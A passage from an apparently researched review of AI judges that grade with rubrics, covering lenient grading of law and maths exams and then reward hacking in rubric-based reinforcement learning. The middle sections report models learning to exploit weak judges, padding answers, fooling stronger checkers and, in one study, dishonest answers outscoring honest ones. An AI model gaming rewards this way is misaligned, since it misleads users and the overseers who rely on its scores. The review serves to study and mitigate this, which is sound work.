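Points for style can't explain GPT-4o's high totals, because language and style are worth only 10 points. Without them, the totals would still be 80, 82 and 77. GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1's judgment 51 points more than the committee did, and 50 of those extra points were for legal provisions and facts. Not knowing the answer can't explain the totals either, because GPT-4o had the correct analysis in its prompt.

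GPT-4.1's writing might have influenced its scores. Its judgment resembled a real ruling, but the examiners found that it relied on earlier rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied. They remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Claude's judgment cited legal provisions that don't exist. An AI judge that took such citations at face value could mistake them for evidence of legal knowledge.

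But Bielik's judgment was badly written. The committee found it too short to understand and lacking in legal terminology, and the only provisions it mentioned came from the case description or were not analyzed. GPT-4o still gave it 28 for legal provisions, and 8 for language, the same as the other two. If the scores had depended on good style, Bielik should have scored far lower. GPT-4o seems to have graded everything leniently and checked very little.

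GPT-4o is an old model, and two of the committee's comments, as Karp and colleagues report them, contradict each other. The committee criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the same case needed one. But a mistake about the number of adjudicators couldn't account for a 28-point gap on legal provisions.

### Naming the error and forgiving it

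A judge can also find an error and take off too little for it. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected and transcribed 224 handwritten student solutions to 14 problems from high-school mathematics exams. Four AI judges marked the transcripts using a reference solution and a rubric that gave points for each step.

The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same score as the human expert on 38% of the solutions and was at least two points off on 26%. GPT-5.2 matched the expert on 34% and was at least two points off on 41%. By comparison, a second person who marked 50 of the solutions gave the same score as the expert on 82% of them and was never two or more points off.

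In one problem, students had to simplify a trigonometric function, describe how it behaves and prove an inequality about it. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. The expert gave the solution 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro called the mistake a "Major Error" but gave the solution 11 points because the later steps were reasonable given the mistake.

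Another student had to find the starting value that makes a sequence geometric, meaning that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The student found the right value by checking the first three terms, but didn't prove that the pattern continues, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both faults, and took off one point for the missing proof and three for the sum. It gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

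Like Gemini in the trigonometry case, many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake. Nagl explains that examiners in German law exams aren't allowed to penalise an error again in the steps that depend on it. But the human markers of these mathematics exams consistently applied a stricter standard.

Mao and colleagues examined 64 solutions on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26 the disagreement was about how much to take off for an error, in 20 it was about gaps in the logic, and in 18 it was about missing steps or unusual presentation. In one of those 18, a student gave the right area for a triangle but skipped much of the required working. Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

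The AI judges that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested on the Thai bar exam were similarly lenient about a missing section of the law, even though one of them called it decisive. A judge's comments can therefore reassure someone who checks them by mentioning the right error, even though the score hardly reflects it.

Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the judge's scoring errors in mathematics. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 solutions that the judge had misscored by at least two points, putting them in a standard format but keeping the reasoning the same. The judge was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them. Even the small improvement may be due to chance, because all 72 were selected for being misscored, and the judge would probably have scored some of them more accurately on a second attempt without any rewriting.

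This test provides less evidence about whether neat writing inflates scores. In the cases the paper describes in detail, the judge had already given too many points, and tidying up a solution would be unlikely to lower its score.

The four judges graded 224 solutions by language models more accurately than the students' solutions to the same problems. Gemini matched the expert on 68% of the models' solutions and 38% of the students'. So text by language models isn't always harder to grade, though BenGER's judge did worse on it. The mathematics judges may have done better on the models' solutions because the mistakes in them were more alike and more predictable than the students'.

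### When style deserves credit

A rubric for a textbook or a patient leaflet should reward clarity, because readers can't use an explanation they don't understand. Length can be a merit too, and the judges were right to prefer Soumik's complete answers to the shortened ones. But it is hard to reward these qualities without also rewarding padding.

Human graders don't always separate style from content either. Nagl's survey cites studies in which they gave higher marks to longer exam answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. A longer answer may contain more law, but neat handwriting doesn't make an argument better. If people and AI judges share such a bias, close agreement between them won't reveal it, so tests that vary the style and keep the content fixed are more informative about the effect of style.

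Public votes on chatbots may have a similar problem. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight models on several benchmarks. Scores on LiveBench and HELM, which use questions with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with HELM was 0.68 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and 0.40 for Arena-Hard Auto, where an AI judge decides. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so these results can't show that the AI judge was worse than the voters.

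Some AI judges are also stricter than people, as most were in Sunkavalli's audit of student essays. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own reports on criminal sentencing and still scored them 0.05 lower overall than the human evaluators did. On how well the reports dealt with the limitations of the data, it gave 0.75, compared with the humans' 0.94.

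Yeadon and colleagues found that AI judges given no guidance marked physics essays more harshly than people did. When the judges saw marked example essays, their average mark came close to the human average. But their ranking of the 55 scripts, each containing five essays, still barely correlated with the human ranking. The human marks may be unreliable too.

A strict judge can still favour good style, since taking the same number of points off every score doesn't change which answer wins.

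Strictness may hurt terse answers most. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. Measured against the raters' verdicts, the judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. The judge might reject an answer that agreed with the facts but wasn't specific enough. A short correct answer like answer A is more likely to be rejected for this reason, because it leaves more unsaid than a long one.

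## What happens when answers are written to satisfy the rubric?

D3's advocates could read most of the judge's criteria and wrote their defences to score well on them. A model trained on the scores can also learn to satisfy criteria it never sees. Its scores may then rise because its answers improve, or because it finds ways to earn points without improving them. The second is rubric gaming, which most researchers call reward hacking. Instructions hidden in an answer can also sway AI judges that grade with rubrics.

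### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. For other work, developers turned to written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that used one fixed set of written principles to guide an AI's feedback on every answer. In 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* gave each question its own rubric. Language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items per question, and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

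During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0). In the earlier checklist formula, an answer lost points for meeting a criterion with a negative weight. Here it earns points by not meeting one.

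Suppose a parent asks what to do about a three-week-old baby with a fever. At that age a fever needs urgent medical care. Answer A says to go to hospital at once, and nothing else. Answer B is a long guide to looking after the baby at home.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 4 | yes | no |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | no | yes |
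| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | 2 | no | yes |
| Lists signs that the baby is getting worse | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −2 | no | no |

Answer A gets (4 + 2) / 12 = 0.5, and answer B gets (6 + 2) / 12 = 0.67. The usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

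Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model wrote four answers like A and four like B, each A would get −1 and each B would get +1. Training would then make dangerous answers like B more likely. An answer that met every requirement would get a reward of 1, higher than either A or B, but training can reinforce it only if the model sometimes writes it.

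### Training with a weak judge and a strong judge

The judge in this example made no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues began their May 2026 study by looking at what happens when a judge does make mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

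A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the training judge and the panel grade the model's answers to 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at this checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated

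$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in medicine, about 25 percentage points.

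The 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's points were undeserved. The rate might also rise somewhat without any extra gaming, because once real progress slows, more of the new credits come from chance variation in the answers and verdicts.

The total rewards are better evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's reward kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says the model lost 25% of its gain, but these figures give about 20%. With the strong judge, the model reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but more than half of the training was wasted or harmful. Each setting had only one training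 run, so we don't know how much the results would vary.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro F1. Panel members scored 0.79 to 0.81, the strong training judge 0.80, and the weak one 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. Because the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15% to 28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

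The paper also offers a way to tell when to stop training without paying for a panel. The researchers show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak judge's reward kept rising until about the end. Developers can use a drop in $\Delta$ as a warning that a model is exploiting the judge, but $\Delta$ can't reveal that the rubric itself is bad, because its ideal is an answer written to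 that rubric.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the panel unanimously rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 write one sentence on why the judge was wrong in each case. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. The criterion requires it to name two side effects and explain how to treat them, and it only names them.
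- In 34.6%, the judge credited content that the answer never stated. The criterion requires a warning against driving, and the judge infers one from "this drug may make you sleepy".
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The criterion requires the correct dose for a child, and the answer discusses children's doses in general.

The judge's prompt included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model seems to have exploited the same weaknesses increasingly often rather than finding new ones. GPT-5.4 wrote the diagnoses and was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements in which it had taken a side.

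In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that judges often give credit for missing content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting whatever the criterion required and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

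In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A better judge makes these errors less common, but the model can still exploit what the rubric leaves out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained with the strong judge on 500 questions. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

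The judges without the rubric also scored the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Rubrics may encourage longer answers because most of their weight rewards including things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of reward criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to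 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. But the study didn't retrain the model with a different mix of criteria, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

All four trained models lost to the original when the judges had no rubric. With the strong judge, the overall score fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the −1.02 in the table, presumably because different judges did the scoring.) On HealthBench questions the drop was 0.24. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on penalties (22.5%), but the model hadn't trained on them, so the smaller drop could have other causes.

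### Are the judges without the rubric right?

The judges without the task-specific rubric are also AI judges, so their verdicts need as much checking as the rubric scores. Their prompt gave them a generic rubric, which defined completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, with level descriptions for each. The experiment therefore compares task-specific criteria with generic ones.

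This generic rubric favours short answers. Under it, the judge should score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness score also depends on the number of false claims, regardless of the answer's length. One or two false claims get a 5, and five or more get a 1. If 3% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 30 claims will contain about one error and one with 100 will contain about three, so the longer answer scores lower even though its claims are just as reliable.

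When training raised an answer's score on the criteria that reward content, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not (−0.01). The lower score for factual correctness therefore doesn't show that the model had become more likely to get any given claim wrong. A patient may still reasonably prefer an answer with one error to an answer with three, even if the share of false claims is the same.

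The three judges at least agreed with one another, each preferring the original model on 68% to 73% of questions. Judges agreed less in a similar experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compare trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model on 66% of questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so at least one judge was badly wrong. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model.

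Answers written for a weaker judge can also fool a stronger one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grading errors in training, describes models that were trained with reasoning judges and produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch gaming. The models' answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

Some experiments avoid this problem by building a known flaw into the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It learned faster when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, the model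 scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after normal training, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Natural biases may be weaker than a bonus of 0.5.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against deliberately flawed checkers and scored every answer with an exact program instead of an AI judge. In every replication, training on a checker that accepted answers it should have rejected led to a lower true score than training on the exact checker. The study didn't use rubrics, but it shows that the pattern isn't just a product of AI judges' opinions.

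Human evidence on rubrics is scarcer. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts compared answers from two trained models without knowing which was which. One model was trained with ordinary rubric rewards, and the other with a method that accounts for how reliable the grading is. The experts preferred the second model by 72 to 9 on HealthBench questions and 79 to 18 on PRBench questions, with the rest tied, so ordinary rubric training evidently left a lot of room for improvement. But they didn't compare either model with the untrained one, the comparison that would settle whether Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model had really become worse.

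Training on a rubric does not always go wrong. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that gains from an expert's rubric held up in three checks that didn't depend on the judge used in training. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, though the paper notes that a short answer can still take shortcuts.

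*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. But it included no dedicated test for gaming, and on PRBench its models' answers grew until 35% to 96% of them reached the length limit. Its results don't show whether the extra text was useful.

### The trouble with adding up points

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the points. A model can miss the decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy extras, as answer B did in the fever example.

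The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own criteria, and appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
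| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary training raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

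Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since answers that were 42% shorter did hardly any better. Length penalties may therefore not be enough. HealthBench Professional's penalty deducts 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), so the 10,900-character reply would lose about 0.26.

ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of it:

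$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the group's total weight. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. The program still adds up the groups' credit, so answer B could earn full credit for a group about home care unless that group's failure clause applied.

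Changing how the points combine therefore helped, but every reward in the table left appropriateness well below the original model's. Training the model to imitate example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's, but lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%.

### Making a rubric harder to game

If the rubric is fixed and opening every answer with a tidy list of points satisfies "well organised", training rewards that habit at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. They still scored all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so the answers' rewards remained comparable.

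Dropout makes it riskier to rely on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight, so training gets a steadier signal to reinforce the second answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

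Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
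|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The largest gain in the study was 7 points, in science. The largest in medicine was 3 points, for a smaller model. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers to the same question did even worse, at 27.0%.

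Dropout mostly slowed the decline and raised the best scores only a little. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would give a better model, scoring 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, than training to the end with dropout. (These peak scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest of many noisy scores.) Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is.

Randomly dropping criteria also works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved Sonnet's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

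Another approach is to look for loopholes before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which one AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would pass an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. The process, called RubricArmor, runs for up to seven rounds.

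Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. The better answer scored higher 77.09% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the agent only described possible flaws instead of writing bad answers, accuracy fell to 71.69%.

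Models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the study didn't track whether the training judge's scores diverged from a stronger judge's during training.

Fan and Yoon have the judge score three things about an answer: whether it satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether that content has support. Only the lowest score counts. Their method raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points compared with ordinary rubric training. PubMedQA questions have fixed answers, so this gain doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion. The method also rewards answers from which a second model can recover the relevant facts, and it revises the rubric during training, so the lowest-score rule may account for only part of the gain.

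Rubrics written by models remain easy to exploit when the honest answer is that nobody knows. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks that demand a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the supplied documents don't contain one. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer written to exploit the rubric claimed 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

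Dishonest answers scored at least as high as honest ones on 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks, depending on which of 11 models had written the rubric. On 45 especially difficult tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but rubrics based on a list of the claims that the evidence allowed were never exploited. That list also defined which answers counted as dishonest, so the result shows only that an author who already knows the loopholes can close them. The rates also depend on who checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping one model's rubrics, the answers and the scores the same, the exploitation rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%.

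## Which changes bring the scores closer to expert verdicts?

Dropping criteria at random and searching for loopholes can make a rubric harder to game. But AI judges also disagree with experts about answers that nobody has optimised to score well. Besides reference answers and pass marks for accuracy, researchers have tried to reduce this disagreement with more specific criteria, smaller items, examples, clearer wording, extra judges, calibration and direct comparison of answers.

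These remedies are easy to overrate because many tests measure something other than agreement with experts. A change can make judges agree more with one another, or raise an agreement figure just by making the labels coarser, without bringing the scores any closer to the experts' verdicts.

### Criteria written for one case

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) directly tested task-specific criteria on German law exams. It had 27 models grade 71 take-home answers to a criminal-law case and 16 answers from a five-hour mock exam in public law. The models used the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass.

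Each model graded every answer three times with each of four prompts. The simplest prompt only asked for a grade. The other three added instructions for the case, along with the grading scheme (the points each part of an answer is worth), the instructor's sample solution, or both. The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa between three of the models and the human graders.

| Judge and exam | Neither | Scheme | Sample solution | Both |
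|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large 3, public law | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3, criminal law | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

On average, the scheme helped the models more than the sample solution did, although the solution contains more law. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest this is because a solution shows what a perfect answer looks like but not how many points an imperfect one deserves.

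GPT-5.1 did worse with every addition, and the cause is unclear. GPT-5-mini improved with the scheme, but its agreement fell again on both exams when the prompt also included the solution. Anyone who adds material to a prompt therefore needs to check that it helps their own judge.

GPT-5's kappa of 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the scheme, but it comes from only 16 answers to one question. If we treat it as a correlation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.97. GPT-5 matched the instructor's grade exactly on only 29% of the public-law answers and was at least two points off on 33%. The kappa is still high because the instructor's grades ranged from 1 to 15, so an error of two points is small by comparison.

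On the criminal-law answers, GPT-5 was at least two points off 58% of the time. These answers were about four times as long and more open-ended. A legal expert had also reconstructed the scheme from the instructor's guidance, so it may not have matched the standard the human graders applied. The study can't show which of these differences mattered.

Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, found a similar benefit on four final exams from American law schools. The exams covered civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*. Eric Posner, one of the researchers, had earlier had a language model grade a contracts exam with little guidance, and was surprised by how closely its grades tracked the official ones.

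In the larger study, Nagl reports that GPT-5's grades on the 205 exams had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's grades when the model had the professor's detailed rubric, and 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly the model grades, so these figures don't show whether the same students would have passed.

When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest discrepancies between the professors' grades and the model's, they found mistakes in both. One professor regraded a question, and the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

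A detailed scheme also helps human graders agree. Nagl describes a German study in which graders' marks for the same exam were spread over 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 points with one, though a different group graded in each case. A scheme may help an AI judge partly by setting a shared standard for questions that experts would otherwise answer differently.

The main drawback of task-specific rubrics is the expert time they take. The Chinese legal benchmark PLawBench needed about three hours of expert time for each task, including its rubric, and Nagl reports that rubrics written by models still fall short of expert ones. Task-specific content can instead come from a reference solution. The judge in the German benchmark BenGER used one alongside ten general criteria and agreed fairly well with reviewers.

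### Splitting the rubric into smaller items

When a rubric lists what an answer must contain, the judge can check each item separately, which should leave less room for a vague overall impression. Nagl reports a gain for LeMAJ, a method that splits a legal answer into separate points and checks each one against the source material. Its correctness scores had a correlation with legal experts' scores of 0.26 on one dataset and 0.70 on another. A judge that scored correctness as a whole had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.08. Splitting the answers also raised agreement between the human experts from 0.77 to 0.88.

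Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-scored texts: argumentative essays, long answers about biology, AI agents' work on biology tasks, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's, adjusted for the length of the scale.

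The simplest method, a single rubric in an ordinary prompt, worked best. It cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. If the error is a share of the scale's range, that is about a third of a point to a full point on a scale from 1 to 5. "Criteria decomposition", which breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, consistently did worse than simpler methods. Giving the judge a list of items showed some promise for small models and for tasks with many criteria, but had no consistent advantage. Methods that used software to improve the prompt also did badly, often because they fitted the prompt too closely to synthetic examples.

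These results may be compatible, because the experts in the two studies did different things. The experts in the RAND tests gave each text a score using a rubric, and a judge that does the same can weigh the text's strengths and weaknesses against each other. A judge that returns twenty separate verdicts needs a formula to combine them, and the formula may not match how experts weigh them. On the American law exams, the most detailed rubric gave the best results, but asking GPT-5 for a score on each element of the rubric also brought no improvement.

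Splitting usually comes with coarser labels, which raise agreement, and this is easy to mistake for better judgment. Suppose an expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 9 out of 10, and the judge gives them 3, 3, 8 and 7. They never give the same score. If we convert both sets of scores to pass or fail with a pass mark of 5, they agree on every answer and kappa rises from below 0.1 to 1. But the expert gave the highest score to the fourth answer and the judge gave it to the third, and the pass/fail labels don't show this disagreement.

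*ResearchRubrics* also found much higher agreement with two labels than with three. The two-label figures counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so a judge's "partially" and a person's "not" now counted as agreement without any regrading. The three AI research agents being graded kept the same ranking, but each one's score fell by 6 to 8 percentage points because partial successes no longer earned credit.

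Coarser labels are harmless when the decision is yes or no, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose, but they are a poor choice for ranking good answers. In the argument tests by Dhole and colleagues, judges picked the better argument more often when they scored each dimension from 1 to 10 than when they answered yes or no.

### Examples and AI-written elaborations

An easier change is to add short examples to a criterion. A criterion that requires a relevant study might list two studies that would count. *ResearchRubrics* compared criteria with and without such examples, using macro F1 to measure agreement with nine human annotators. Adding examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points with two possible labels and by about 3 to 4 points with three.

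Having a language model expand the criteria had a much larger effect, but it lowered agreement with experts. With two labels, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to random guessing. With three labels, it fell by 15 to 19 points. The paper attributes the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis, and concludes that automatic expansion can't replace expert editing.

The size of the fall may reflect the standard of comparison more than the judge's skill. The human graders presumably used the original criteria. If a model changes "cites a relevant study" to "cites at least two recent peer-reviewed studies", the judge can apply the new criterion perfectly and still disagree with the human graders. This is a good reason to avoid unsupervised rewriting, but it doesn't show that longer criteria are harder to apply.

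The figures are also for only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the changes might affect other judges differently. The annotators had strong backgrounds in science or technology and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in every subject they graded.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges disagree about

If five judges reach different verdicts on the same criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. Their disagreement could show, without human ratings, which clauses to fix. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in October 2026 with three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

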